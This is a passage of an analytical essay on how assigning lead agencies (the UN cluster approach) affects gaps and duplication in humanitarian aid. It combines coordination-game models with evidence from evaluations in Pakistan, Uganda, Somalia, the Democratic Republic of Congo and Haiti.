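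This result does not depend on false beliefs. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that the book deals only with "fully objective" theories, in which a person's obligations depend on the actual situation.

Regan agrees that it is in some sense obvious that any two sensible agents would push, but he denies that act-utilitarianism explains this, since under that theory Whiff should not push if Poof, for whatever reason, doesn't. He also considers a rule of thumb on which each agent treats the other as equally likely to push or not. The rule works here, because pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. But if Whiff's pushing alone were worth 5 instead of 0, Whiff would follow the rule and push (7.5 against 3), Poof would follow it and hold back (5.5 against 5), and they would end up with 5.

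As a point about moral theory this seems right. As a model of aid agencies the table is not very worrying, because two agencies that could both see the 10 would go for it. Another of Regan's tables is closer to the problem of gaps and duplication. In it the two agents must do different things:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 3 | 4 |
| Whiff does not push | 4 | 0 |

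Here, "push" means "send a team". Meeting some need is worth 5 units, and each agency that sends a team gives up 1 unit of help elsewhere. The result is 4 if one agency goes, 3 if both go, and 0 if neither goes. The agencies are alike, so any reason for Whiff to stay at home applies equally to Poof, and no outcome stands out as the 10 did.

*Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* makes a similar point about institutions, observing that a duty to make things go as well as possible gives no individual agent a definite responsibility, because the result depends on so many agents. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, argues that altruists who each pick their own best act often do worse than altruists who reason as a team. Regan proposes a remedy of this kind, in which each agent finds out who else is willing to co-operate and then plays a part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone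 outside it behaves. But even his ideal co-operators, who want to follow the same plan, must somehow settle on one when two are equally good, as they are in this table.

### Ten agencies, ten districts

Agents that share a goal can still do worse if they can't settle on who does what. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case with two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The outcome is worth 2 if the taxis take one group each and 1 if both go for the same group. When both taxis must follow the same rule, the best rule is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can do better by changing only its own rule, because every choice yields 1.5 on average against a coin-tosser. With assigned trips, they would get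 2 every time.

The loss is larger with more agents. Suppose ten agencies face ten districts in equal need, each district needs one agency, and each agency picks a district at random. Any one agency misses a given district with probability 0.9, so all ten miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, three or four districts get no agency, about 39% get exactly one, and 26% get two or more. The agencies cover all ten districts only about once in 2,800 tries. If they all choose using the same odds, no other odds would cover more districts on average. Every empty district means one surplus agency elsewhere, so in this example gaps and duplication are the same failure.

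All ten agencies know exactly what each district needs. A map of who is working where, drawn up afterwards, might show two agencies in one district and none in the next, but it wouldn't show which agency should move. Both may set off for the empty district, or each may wait for the other to go. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to move, they will separate half the time, so they will need two tries on average, and each try may involve moving a team.

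### One gap, many helpers

Now suppose there is one gap, worth *b* to fill, and one responder is enough to fill it. Each agency that responds gives up help worth *c* elsewhere, with *c* smaller than *b*. There are *n* identical agencies that can't communicate, and each stays away with probability *q*. What *q* would be best for all of them to use?

All of them stay away with probability qⁿ, so the gap gets filled with probability 1 − qⁿ. On average n(1 − q) agencies respond, at a cost of *c* each. The expected value is therefore

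V = b(1 − qⁿ) − cn(1 − q).

Its slope as *q* changes is −bnqⁿ⁻¹ + cn, which is zero when

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

The slope only falls as *q* rises, so this point is a maximum. We get the same formula by considering a single agency's choice. Its response makes a difference only if the other n − 1 agencies stay away, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. Responding is worth bqⁿ⁻¹ on average and costs *c*, and when these are equal the agency can't gain by changing its behaviour. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that when interchangeable agents share one payoff, any strategy that is even locally the best for all of them to use is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by departing from it alone.

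With ten agencies and c/b = 0.2, *q* is the ninth root of 0.2, or about 0.84. No agency comes about 17% of the time, and two or more come about half the time. The next table uses the values from the team-sending example (*b* = 5 and *c* = 1) and varies only the number of agencies. A single assigned agency would produce 4 in every row.

| Agencies | Each stays away | Nobody comes | Exactly one comes | Two or more come | Average value |
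|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 33% | 53% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 33% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 98% | 20% | 32% | 48% | 2.4 |

Regan worked out the case in the row for two agencies and also found that each should push with probability 4/5, for an average of 3.2. In the lower rows, extra helpers make things worse, although every one of them wants the gap filled. As their number grows, the chance that nobody comes rises toward c/b, which is 20% here.

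Even these results are optimistic, because they assume that the agencies all know *n*, *b* and *c* and use the same odds. Regan also points out that when the other agents randomize correctly, the remaining agent does equally well whatever it does. Its own calculation therefore gives it no reason to randomize, so agents need a shared practice even to do that correctly.

Dividing roles isn't always worth the effort. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all take the same simple action. They earn very slightly more than 1 if exactly one robot takes a second action while the other nine take a third, and any other combination earns nothing. Without a way to choose which robot takes the second action, all ten should take the simple one, and having a way to choose would gain them almost nothing. Similarly, if every agency in a district can usefully repeat the same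 advice about boiling water, nobody needs to be in charge of it.

### Ignorance and selfishness

Assigned leads could also help for reasons unrelated to ties. An agency may not know that a district lacks water, in which case the remedy is a survey. Or it may know but prefer a project that would bring better publicity, in which case the remedy is money or pressure. In the examples above, every agency knows and cares about the need but doesn't know what the others will do. An agency can't learn this from a survey while the others are still deciding on the same basis.

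Much of the research on this kind of problem concerns selfish people. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer can secure a benefit for a whole group at a personal cost, and everyone would rather someone else did it. An invented example with ten villagers and a broken pump shows how much of the trouble comes from selfishness. Each villager gains 5 if somebody mends the pump, and anyone who comes to mend it loses 1. Selfish villagers each weigh that loss against their own gain of 5, so c/b is again 0.2, and nobody comes 17% of the time. Villagers who care equally about all ten weigh it against the total gain of 50, so c/b falls to 0.02. The chance that nobody comes drops to 1.3%, but the chance that two or more come, duplicating the work, rises from 51% to 92%.

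The villagers could instead ask for volunteers and pick one. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that in a selfish group, the chance that nobody acts still rises with the number of people. Villagers with a common goal would all volunteer, since only one of them would have to do the work, and that person would mend the pump every time. Picking one volunteer therefore solves the coordination problem for people who share a goal, but does little to motivate selfish people to volunteer.

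Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the selfish game in the laboratory in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* and found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. A lower rate per person doesn't by itself mean that more groups went without a volunteer, and the experiment didn't test how people with a shared goal would behave. The aid system isn't a clean test either, because a cluster lead also gathers information and gives donors someone to blame. Even if gaps shrank after 2005, the improvement could have come from better knowledge or stronger motives as well as from settled roles.

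### Other ways to break the tie

The argument so far shows that equally able helpers need something to tell them apart. It doesn't show that they need a lead agency.

Ten agencies in one room can talk and divide ten districts among themselves in a few minutes. Regan notes that people may have no chance to communicate before they must act, and that a small gain may not justify the trouble of making an agreement. He also argues that an agreement settles nothing for strict act-utilitarians, because if one party breaks it, the other does best to break it too. That is less of a worry for organizations that usually keep their word, and Regan allows that his own co-operators would find promises useful in practice. The number of organizations is a bigger obstacle, as the constant meetings in Banda Aceh showed.

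Agencies could choose one after another, with each new arrival checking a shared map and taking an empty district until all ten are covered. This takes little effort and needs nobody in charge, but it depends on the map being current. If a decision takes two weeks to appear, agencies that choose during those two weeks can't see it. The order of arrival also matters when agencies differ in where they can work. An agency that can work anywhere may take the only district a later arrival can reach, and even an informed agency would avoid this only if it knew who was coming.

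Drawing lots would cover every district at once, but it requires agreement on who is in the draw and doesn't account for what each agency is good at.

Organizations could also rely on a convention, such as that the nearest agency responds. Regan, following the economist Thomas Schelling, describes how people match their choices without speaking. If two people must each write "heads" or "tails" and try to match, most will write "heads". Precedent can also help when people need to do different things. Two agents who once happened to split a job successfully can each repeat their half the next time.

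Visible differences between helpers can partly settle who acts. In *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue that someone volunteers more readily when group members differ. In an earlier experiment, *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game*, costs or benefits varied between players, and Schelling's idea of an obvious choice fitted their behaviour better than the formula that assumes players randomize.

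Aid agencies differ a great deal, which weakens the case for formal assignment in sectors where one agency was the obvious lead, as the World Food Programme was for food. The case is stronger for camp management and the protection of displaced people, where no agency was the obvious choice.

### What a standing lead adds, and what it risks

A standing lead saves time compared with these devices. The agency is assigned before the earthquake, so nobody has to call a meeting to choose it, and it can train people for a job it knows it will have. The lead is also a default, because it is still responsible for acting if the meeting ends without a decision or the map is out of date.

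A lead can also watch the whole sector for unmet needs. Drawing lots or following a convention only divides up needs that somebody has already noticed, and noticing them takes work. One agency is enough to do this work, but any of ten could do it, and each would rather spend the effort on direct help. The watching is therefore itself a gap of the kind in the table above, and well-meaning agencies that didn't coordinate would sometimes leave it undone.

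None of this requires power over the other agencies, provided they share a goal. There are more than 3.6 million ways to match ten agencies to ten identical districts, all equally good. Once the lead publishes one and the agencies expect each other to follow it, no agency can improve the result by going to a different district. A cluster lead's lack of authority becomes a problem when agencies want different things or disagree about what is needed.

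An assignment can also be wrong, or people can hold to it too rigidly. Regan compares moral rules to the separate parts in a piece of music. A chorus can sound decent if each singer knows one part and ignores the rest, but it sings its best only if everyone listens to everyone else. An agency that stops looking at a sector because another agency leads it makes the same mistake as a singer who ignores the other parts.

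The team-sending example shows roughly how much is lost when an assigned lead is unreliable. Suppose the lead responds to the gap but fails three times in ten, while nine capable agencies stand back. The average value is 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, which is no better than the ten would have done without an assignment. If the scheme also names a second agency, which steps in whenever the lead fails and always succeeds, the average rises to 5 − 1 − 0.3 = 3.7, as long as somebody notices the failure in time to help.

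## Did assigned leads reduce gaps and duplication?

Assigned leads probably reduced gaps and duplication, but nobody knows by how much. Most aid workers who had seen both systems thought clusters dealt with gaps better than the old arrangements had. Evaluators also found specific places where a cluster had ended duplicated work or a lead agency had taken on a neglected job. The evidence is better for less duplication than for fewer gaps. No study has measured whether people in emergencies fared better because each sector had a lead.

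### An improvised start in Pakistan

The earthquake of 8 October 2005 killed more than 75,000 people in Pakistan and India and left 2.8 million without shelter, according to the *Review of Norwegian Earthquake Assistance to Pakistan 2005 and 2006*. The clusters were less than a month old and still had no written guidance. Andrew MacLeod, chief of operations at the UN's coordination centre for the earthquake, later wrote in *Forced Migration Review* that their use there was an "ad hoc experiment".

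A team of eight from several agencies spent ten days in Pakistan in February 2006 to evaluate the cluster approach. According to the IASC's *Real-Time Evaluation of the Application of the Cluster Approach* (2006), clusters had given agencies a single, recognizable framework for working together amid chaos. But few of the people the team interviewed could explain what a provider of last resort was, and many saw little difference between a cluster and the older practice of naming a lead for a sector. Clusters were weak at planning, managing information and identifying gaps. The technical clusters generally did well, as did those with a counterpart in the Pakistani government.

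The charity ActionAid interviewed local and international NGOs, UN staff, donors and survivors over three weeks in the February and March after the Pakistan earthquake, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The UN Cluster Approach in the Pakistan earthquake response*. ActionAid reported in its full report, *The Evolving UN Cluster Approach in the Aftermath of the Pakistan Earthquake*, that clusters and sub-clusters multiplied until NGOs struggled to keep track of how many there were.

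In Pakistan, one decision created a gap even though the camp management sector had a lead. The cluster agreed a strategy, which the government endorsed, that made camp managers responsible only for sites that had at least 50 tents and could be reached by road. Stoddard and colleagues point out that this left out people in smaller and more remote settlements.

Pakistan is a poor test of assigned responsibility, because many of the people involved didn't know what their agencies had agreed to do. Even a good result would have been hard to credit to the clusters, since the IASC's evaluators thought the success of the whole relief effort had depended on the competence of Pakistan's government and army. They considered it too early to judge what difference the clusters had made.

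### Gaps filled one at a time

Stoddard and four other researchers carried out the IASC's two-year review in 2007. They visited Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, and interviewed people working on Somalia from Nairobi. They also studied six sudden emergencies, including the Pakistan earthquake, mainly from documents. They interviewed more than 400 people in all, and another 334 completed an online survey.

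Most lead agencies in these countries could name gaps their clusters had helped fill. In northern Uganda, the protection cluster noticed that organizations were running duplicate programmes in the same region. After discussion, one moved its programme to an area that had none. During droughts in Somalia, UNICEF saw that some places lacked water and sanitation services and recruited more local NGOs to provide them. Several leads said clusters also helped steer newly arrived organizations towards neglected areas, which is easier than moving a programme that has already hired staff and rented an office.

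In Uganda, the cluster settled which organizations would move when any of them could have. They may not have needed a lead agency for this, since an ordinary meeting with a good map might have had the same result.

UNHCR's expansion is better evidence that assigning leads reduced gaps. Before the reform, UNHCR had no presence in south and central Somalia. By 2007 it had a network of more than 30 national partners there, who monitored threats to civilians and tracked displacement. In northern Uganda, where it had previously worked only with refugees, it added protection and camp management for people displaced within the country. It arrived late, and its own evaluators thought the first staff were too junior and stayed too briefly. Still, both UNHCR and its partners told Stoddard and colleagues that its presence would have been far smaller without the cluster approach.

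After the IASC made UNHCR responsible for this kind of work, UNHCR hired staff and expanded into new places. That is roughly what one would expect if the lack of an assigned lead had been part of the problem in Darfur. It doesn't show that the new presence helped displaced people, because a monitor can record an attack on a village without being able to prevent the next one.

Stoddard and colleagues found that most of the improvement in filling gaps was on a small scale, within one sector and one area. Many local needs remained unmet in every country they studied, and in Somalia some of these were huge. They found few signs of gap-filling in the early sudden emergencies, although after the 2006 typhoons in the Philippines, every part of the response had an agency covering it.

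### What aid workers thought

In the survey, 68 per cent of respondents said clusters had improved the identification and filling of gaps. The question was meant for people who had also worked in emergencies without clusters, so respondents were comparing one crisis with their memory of another. Asked more broadly whether clusters had added value, 50 per cent said yes, 43 per cent said they had not yet but might, and 8 per cent said they were unlikely to.

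The sample was not representative. UN staff made up 62 per cent of respondents but only about 29 per cent of aid workers in the field, by an estimate for 2005 that leaves out the Red Cross federation and national societies. Almost a third of all respondents worked for UNICEF. Six per cent of UN respondents and 12 per cent of the others thought clusters were unlikely to add value. Weighting the two groups by their estimated shares of field workers raises the overall figure only from 8 to about 10 per cent. But weighting can't correct for people choosing whether to answer, and those with strong feelings about clusters, in either direction, were probably more likely to respond.

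International NGOs, many of which still resented how the reform began, rated clusters lower than the UN did on everything. But they also ranked gap-filling and joint planning as the biggest improvements, which is stronger evidence than praise from a lead agency. Even the harshest critics among the non-UN interviewees did not want to return to the old system.

Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross both stayed outside the cluster approach, yet Stoddard and colleagues found their staff informally attending cluster meetings in almost every place studied. They had no obligation to attend, so they presumably found the meetings useful, most likely for information, but their attendance doesn't show that gaps shrank.

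One result seems to contradict the story about UNHCR. Only 28 per cent of respondents who had worked mainly in protection said their cluster had added value, compared with 69 per cent for emergency telecommunications. Protection's share was the lowest of any cluster with enough responses to compare. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because 86 per cent of the telecommunications respondents worked for the UN. Protection is also harder, because an agency can double its staff and still be unable to keep most people safe, while a telecommunications team that installs a radio network has visibly finished something.

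### Less duplication, but still too few teams

*Cluster Approach Evaluation 2* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) was meant to show what clusters had done for the people receiving aid. Between September and December 2009, the eight evaluators and their colleagues studied Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory and Uganda. They read documents, sat in on meetings, interviewed aid workers, and rated clusters in each country on the same 19 indicators. Unlike the researchers in 2007, they also held group discussions with people affected by the crises.

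The most confident findings were that clusters reduced duplication. Organizations often discovered, at a cluster meeting or from a table of who was working where, that they were planning similar projects for the same area. The clearest examples involved purpose-built databases. Shelter clusters in Haiti and the Palestinian territory kept records that showed when people had claimed the same help more than once, and an education database in Uganda identified absentee teachers. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the food security cluster listed projects during planning, when they were still easy to change.

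Coverage had also improved for some needs that agencies had barely attended to before, including sexual and other gender-based violence, child protection and, in the Palestinian territory, disability. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, it had improved across protection, water and sanitation, education and nutrition. But Steets and colleagues judged the overall effect on coverage to be limited. People in Myanmar, the Palestinian territory, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda had not noticed any marked change in the level or quality of aid around the time clusters were introduced. Many clusters also had no explicit goal of organizing a response to the worst gaps.

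Duplication may be easier to reduce than gaps because real emergencies have far fewer teams than places that need them. If there were one team for every district, moving the duplicate teams would fill all the gaps. But suppose donors pay for 60 teams in a country with 100 equally needy districts, and 15 of those teams duplicate the work of others. Then 45 districts have a team and 55 have none. Even if a cluster moved all 15 duplicate teams to districts without one, 40 districts would still have none.

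A second obstacle is that the data that clusters regularly collect show overlaps better than gaps, as Knox Clarke and Campbell (2015) observe in *Exploring Coordination in Humanitarian Clusters*. If two organizations submit plans for the same village, both will appear in a table, but a village that no organization has visited may be missing from it. Knox Clarke and Campbell worked for ALNAP, a network that studies the performance of humanitarian aid, and drew on earlier evaluations, a questionnaire, and interviews with more than 100 cluster members and coordinators. Most interviewees thought clusters prevented duplication, but in at least two countries some said their cluster had not.

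They also looked at how closely members worked together, and distinguished three levels. In communication, organizations share information and use it as they like. In alignment, each keeps its own plan but adjusts it to fit the others. In collaboration, they work together on a single common plan. Clusters overwhelmingly worked by alignment. Members usually chose their own activities first and then combined them into a joint strategy, and one interviewee was not sure of having read the strategy.

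This isn't necessarily a failure, since alignment is enough to stop two organizations from drilling wells in the same village. But it helps less when a district needs a team and every organization already has other plans. Evaluators working for FAO and the World Food Programme had reached a similar view of the food security cluster in 2014. Knox Clarke and Campbell report that the evaluators found most food security clusters good at exchanging information, giving guidance and preventing duplication, but that most did not get as far as organizing a joint response.

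Repeated needs assessments were one kind of duplication that persisted in 2009. People in Myanmar and Uganda told Steets and colleagues that one organization after another asked them the same questions. Aid workers knew about this, but an organization uses its own assessment to raise money and gain a foothold in an area, so it has a strong reason to keep doing one even after another organization has shared its results. Wholly beneficent organizations would not have this particular reason to repeat an assessment.

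### Was it worth the money?

Donors gave more than $57 million to the global appeals for clusters between April 2006 and March 2008, or about 0.74 per cent of all humanitarian aid in 2006 and 2007. Coordination within a country also cost well under 1 per cent of the aid going there. In the Palestinian territory, for example, it cost about $4.6 million in 2009, or a little over 0.6 per cent. These sums exclude the time members spent on cluster work.

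Steets and colleagues concluded that the benefits "already slightly outweigh" the costs and shortcomings. They relied on judgment rather than calculation, since they had no figure for the value of the benefits, and some of the shortcomings, such as the exclusion of local organizations, are hard to price.

In terms of money alone, coordination that costs $1 million out of every $100 million in aid roughly breaks even once it moves $1 million of wholly redundant work to a place where it is useful. That would not have been hard after the tsunami, when some Sri Lankan districts had hundreds of surplus boats. In a poorly funded crisis with little duplication, a cluster would have to justify its cost in another way, such as by spotting a neglected need or improving the quality of the work.

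### Evaluations since 2013

Much of the later research evaluates how well a particular agency has led. In 2013, UNICEF commissioned independent consultants to evaluate its own lead role. Their report, *Evaluation of UNICEF's Cluster Lead Agency Role in Humanitarian Action* (Kirk, 2013), mainly synthesized existing evaluations and covered eight places, including Haiti, South Sudan and Tajikistan. According to the IASC's *UNICEF's Cluster Lead Agency (CLA) Role*, earlier reviews of UNICEF's work in emergencies had suggested that it took the role seriously but still had difficulties with it. UNICEF's evaluation office evaluated the role again in 2020 and 2021, as it describes in *The 'CLARE II' Evaluation and the Review of the Global Education Cluster Co-Leadership*. UNHCR (2017) published a similar evaluation of its leadership of the protection cluster, which then had 26 country clusters under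 UNHCR.

Such studies can help an agency lead better, but they are only indirect evidence on whether there should be a lead agency, because every country they cover has one. Comparing a country where UNICEF leads well with one where it leads badly shows something about leadership, but not what would have happened in either country without a lead.

Clusters also survey their own members. For the Food Security Cluster's *2024 – Cluster Coordination Performance Report* (2025), 1,093 of 1,722 active partners (63 per cent) responded, a much larger share of the relevant people than the 2007 survey reached. They gave their clusters an average score of 88 per cent for overall performance. But this measures satisfaction only among organizations that still take part. The survey left out NGOs that had given up on the cluster and the people whom the partners feed.

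The most recent large study is the WHO's *Formative evaluation of the Global Health Cluster*, carried out in 2024 and 2025 and covering the years since 2014. Evaluators compared the cluster's work with a theory of how it was supposed to produce results, a design that WHO describes as non-experimental. They found the cluster highly relevant and efficient with limited resources, and said it had met many of its strategic objectives, according to EMPHNET's *Evaluation of WHO's coordination in health emergencies helps guide humanitarian reforms*, a summary from a regional public health network. They also said that the cluster, two decades after Pakistan, still needed better monitoring to show what its members achieved together.

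Figures in the same evaluation suggest a limit to how much any coordination system can reduce gaps. WHO reports that in March 2025 health clusters in 28 countries had 2,072 partner organizations, which had asked for about $3.16 billion and secured $237 million, or 7.5 per cent. More money may have come later in the year. But even the full request was for a plan to reach 79.9 million people, 48 per cent of those in need, though governments and organizations outside the clusters would have reached some of the rest. If a health cluster had eliminated every overlap among its members, most of this shortfall would still have remained.

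### Why nobody can say how much clusters helped

It was hard to tell what clusters changed in both of the big evaluations, because the evaluators mostly did not know what coverage had been like before clusters or in similar emergencies without them. Stoddard and colleagues could not say whether clusters had got staff and equipment to sudden emergencies faster, partly because nobody had recorded how long it used to take. Many of the people they interviewed in the field had arrived too recently to compare the two systems. The evaluators sensibly gave more weight to interviewees who had been there longer, but this meant relying on fewer people's memories.

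Steets and colleagues said they could not measure the clusters' impact because they had no sound comparison. An inter-agency committee had already chosen the six countries to be evaluated, and all of them had clusters. Within those countries, the evaluators found some crisis regions without active clusters, but conditions there differed too much from those elsewhere for a meaningful comparison. They could not compare one place over time either, because security, funding, the weather and the movements of displaced people were all changing at once.

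The choice of some locations may have made the clusters look better than they were. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the 2007 team went to the capital and to South Kivu, where most people agreed the system worked well, and dropped a planned trip to Katanga for lack of time. The Somalia team stayed in Nairobi because they assumed they couldn't enter Somalia, but learned on arrival that they could have. They tried to make up for it by telephone. None of the 2007 interviewees were receiving aid.

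A better test was possible in principle, because the IASC introduced clusters gradually, starting with a few countries. Somebody could have recorded a few simple facts in a dozen crises beforehand, such as how much clean water people had or how many camps had a manager, and then compared the countries that got clusters early with those that got them late. The result would have been noisy, because there were so few countries and the intensity of wars changes over time, but a large effect might still have shown.

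### Assignment, information, money and staff

Even if gaps did shrink, other changes could explain it, most obviously the increase in funding. Between 2005 and 2006, as clusters were introduced, humanitarian funding for the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda and Somalia rose by 56 per cent, and the number of organizations receiving it rose by 32 per cent. Stoddard and colleagues thought that political events and greater public attention probably contributed more to the increase than clusters did.

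In the example of 60 teams and 100 districts, 56 per cent more money would pay for about 94 teams. If a quarter of them still duplicated the work of others, about 70 districts would have a team, and the number without one would fall from 55 to 30. That is a bigger improvement than perfect coordination of the original 60 teams would have produced. An aid worker there could truthfully report that far fewer districts lacked help, and people might easily, but wrongly, credit the new coordination system.

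Clusters also completed more of their basic tasks, such as agreeing terms of reference and setting up information systems, when they always had a coordinator who had no other programme to manage. This suggests that naming a lead does little unless the agency also pays someone to do the work. The reform gave agencies a reason to hire coordinators, but a donor could have paid for full-time coordinators in OCHA without making any agency responsible for a sector.

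Better information probably explains much of the drop in duplication. In the cases that Steets and colleagues found most convincing, a database or a list of planned projects revealed the overlap. Some information systems developed outside the lead agencies, such as a shared information unit in Myanmar. Knox Clarke and Campbell found reports that sharing information had helped somewhat even in clusters that were otherwise not very successful.

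Assignment can't be fully separated from these other causes, because it caused some of them. Lead agencies told Stoddard and colleagues that they were mapping needs and services as a direct result of their new responsibilities, and most said the same of a significant part of their extra staff. Someone has to keep the map up to date, and in the emergencies without clusters that Knox Clarke and Campbell read about, shared information was most conspicuously missing.

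Assigning a lead is the most likely reason a gap closed when agencies had known about the need for years without acting on it. More information would not have brought UNHCR to displaced people in central Somalia, just as information did not bring camp managers to Darfur. More money might have, but agencies with money after the tsunami had often spent it on the same popular projects. Similarly, child protection got more attention after the reform named UNICEF to oversee it, as did gender-based violence after the reform named UNICEF and the UN Population Fund to oversee it together.

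Naming a lead did not always fill a gap, however. By 2010 the system had also named agencies to look after gender, age, the environment and HIV/AIDS across all the clusters, but Steets and colleagues found that clusters in the six countries had done hardly anything about these issues. The named agencies had to work through clusters that other agencies led, whereas UNHCR could send its own people to Somalia.

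## What happens when a lead agency does not fill a gap?

When a lead agency does not fill a gap, the gap usually remains and the agency usually keeps its role. Some lead agencies did fill gaps themselves, as providers of last resort, but mostly where they already had the money.

### A duty that nobody invoked

By late 2007, Stoddard and colleagues had found no lead agency acting as provider of last resort, and no country team asking one to, although large gaps remained in places such as Somalia. Lead agencies were asking donors for more money and looking for more partners, with mixed success, but weren't spending from their own budgets. In September 2006, NGOs working in Somalia had complained in a letter that the UN was pushing the duty onto them, in a dangerous country, without covering the cost of starting new operations.

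A few cluster coordinators said their agencies could not fill the bigger gaps, which was surely true of the biggest ones. But lead agencies and Humanitarian Coordinators also disagreed about when the duty to fill gaps applied, because it had no agreed threshold.

It is hard to set a threshold for when the duty applies. If the duty in the invented district applied only when people got less than half the agreed minimum of 15 litres of water a day, it would lapse once the NGO's four trucks raised the supply to 9 litres, although people would still be 6 litres short. If the threshold were the full minimum, the duty might apply in more places than any agency could serve. Without a rule, the decision is easy to put off, and the coordinator who knows most about the gap works for the agency that would have to pay.

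One suggestion was a last-resort fund, either inside each lead agency or attached to the UN's central emergency fund or to a pooled fund for one country. If each gap cost $162,000 to fill, as the missing trucks would in the invented district, $10 million would cover about 60 gaps. But $10 million is less than 1% of a shortfall like the $2.9 billion that health clusters reported in March 2025, so somebody would still have to decide which gaps qualified. Donors and NGOs might also hold back if they expected the fund to pay. That risk seems worth taking with a small fund, because a lead agency with no money can't do the work anyway.

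### Leads that did step in

In the survey for the 2010 evaluation, 26 per cent of respondents said they had seen a lead act as provider of last resort. This figure doesn't show how often leads did so, because several respondents may have seen the same case. Steets and colleagues found that most leads only appealed to donors, which made them "advocates of last resort".

The exceptions had money or supplies they could draw on. UNICEF could use emergency budget lines, borrow from its regular programmes or release its emergency stocks. The World Food Programme had a special account for starting food, logistics and telecommunications work early in an emergency.

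After tropical storms and hurricanes hit Haiti in August and September 2008, UNICEF paid to fill gaps in education and nutrition, the World Food Programme in food and logistics, and the UN Development Programme in early recovery (Binder and Grünewald, 2010, *IASC Cluster Approach Evaluation, 2nd Phase Country Study*). The agencies used their existing country budgets, and their headquarters almost never sent more money. The Development Programme reported that its fund for cleaning up Gonaïves, the hardest-hit area, had led others to contribute. Even so, Binder and Grünewald found no evidence, outside logistics, that clusters had helped fill gaps better overall.

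IOM did much more in Haiti after the earthquake of January 2010. It led the cluster for camp coordination and also ran camps itself. By September it was managing 120 of them, according to an IOM weekly report cited in Heath's *Managing the 'Republic of NGOs'* (2013). Evaluators of IOM's work in Haiti praised it for taking on a last-resort commitment that other leads rarely carried out. IOM's task was easier in some ways than managing Darfur's leaderless camps would have been, since donors were giving generously and Haiti is a small country.

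When the Haitian government closed camps, human rights advocates accused IOM of failing to stop the closures and of making evictions look legitimate. Heath says it isn't clear that another agency would have acted differently. But he notes that IOM has a reputation for believing it can't tell governments what to do, and that it puts less weight on broad principles than some other agencies. The choice of lead agency can therefore affect how people are treated, as well as whether anyone helps them.

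### Why weak leads kept their role

By 2007, Humanitarian Coordinators had not shown that they could replace a lead agency that performed poorly. Stoddard and colleagues found that the Emergency Relief Coordinator had no means of holding the global leads to account. Steets and colleagues found that accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator was still minimal in five of the six countries they studied. They point out that holding an agency to account requires a standard to judge it by, information about what it did, and some way to reward or punish it. Humanitarian Coordinators often lacked the information. Many also ran the UN's development work in the country or helped lead a UN mission, and some had little background in humanitarian work. Cluster coordinators reported through the heads of their own agencies, who often didn't know what was happening in the cluster. OCHA could collect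 the information, but it had no authority over the cluster coordinators.

Binder and Grünewald judged that UNICEF in nutrition and FAO in agriculture lacked the capacity or technical skill to lead effectively after the 2008 storms in Haiti. The Humanitarian Coordinator did not deal directly with the leads and relied on OCHA, which was too weak to keep the Coordinator informed. Neither agency faced the consequences that the evaluators thought necessary. UNICEF had spent its own money to fill gaps in nutrition, so an agency can meet its duty as provider of last resort and still lead its cluster badly.

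A Humanitarian Coordinator who wants to dismiss a lead also has to find another. In Haiti, where UNHCR had no office, the UN human rights office agreed to lead the protection cluster only under heavy pressure from the Coordinator and the global cluster. Many organizations distrusted the choice because the office was part of a UN mission that supported the Haitian police, which had expelled displaced people from schools where they were sheltering. Losing the role may not be much of a punishment either. Leading a cluster takes staff and money, and an agency that leads badly because it lacks them might be glad to stop.

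The Democratic Republic of Congo was the exception among the six countries. OCHA gave the Humanitarian Coordinator an unofficial assessment of the clusters twice a year. The Coordinator used this better information to press leads to carry out their duties, and needed no new legal power to do so.

Elsewhere, cluster members did more than the Humanitarian Coordinator to hold one another to account. They commented on each other's project proposals for joint funding appeals, which improved the projects and reduced duplication. In Haiti, members also demanded more commitment and better leadership from the leads. Members probably had more influence because they knew the sector and saw the lead's work firsthand. But their oversight was still limited. Steets and colleagues found no cluster with a system for checking whether members kept to agreed standards, partly because coordinators and leads did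 not see policing members as their job.

### The earthquake in Haiti

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Port-au-Prince. The government estimated that 230,000 people died, though other estimates differ. More than 2 million people left their homes. Grünewald and Binder (2010) studied the response up to April for the IASC in *Inter-agency real-time evaluation in Haiti*. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 170 people from Haitian institutions and international agencies, and more than 150 Haitians.

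Over 1,000 international organizations had provided aid in Haiti by May, compared with more than 300 agencies that reached Aceh in the first month after the tsunami. More than 400 NGOs registered with the health cluster alone, according to Policy Options' *Haiti aid alone will not fix a broken country* (2012). Donors had supplied about $855 million, or 57 per cent of a $1.5 billion appeal.

The clusters started quickly. The food cluster provided food to 3.5 million people, and the shelter cluster distributed over half a million tarpaulins. But Grünewald and Binder called the first months a "missed opportunity" because the quick start and plentiful money, staff and military equipment did not lead to timely results. They blamed the scale of the disaster, methods that didn't suit a city, weak leadership, and an uncontrollable flow of small, often inexperienced NGOs. The earthquake had also hit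 the government and the UN, which disrupted command at the centre. Rural areas got too little attention.

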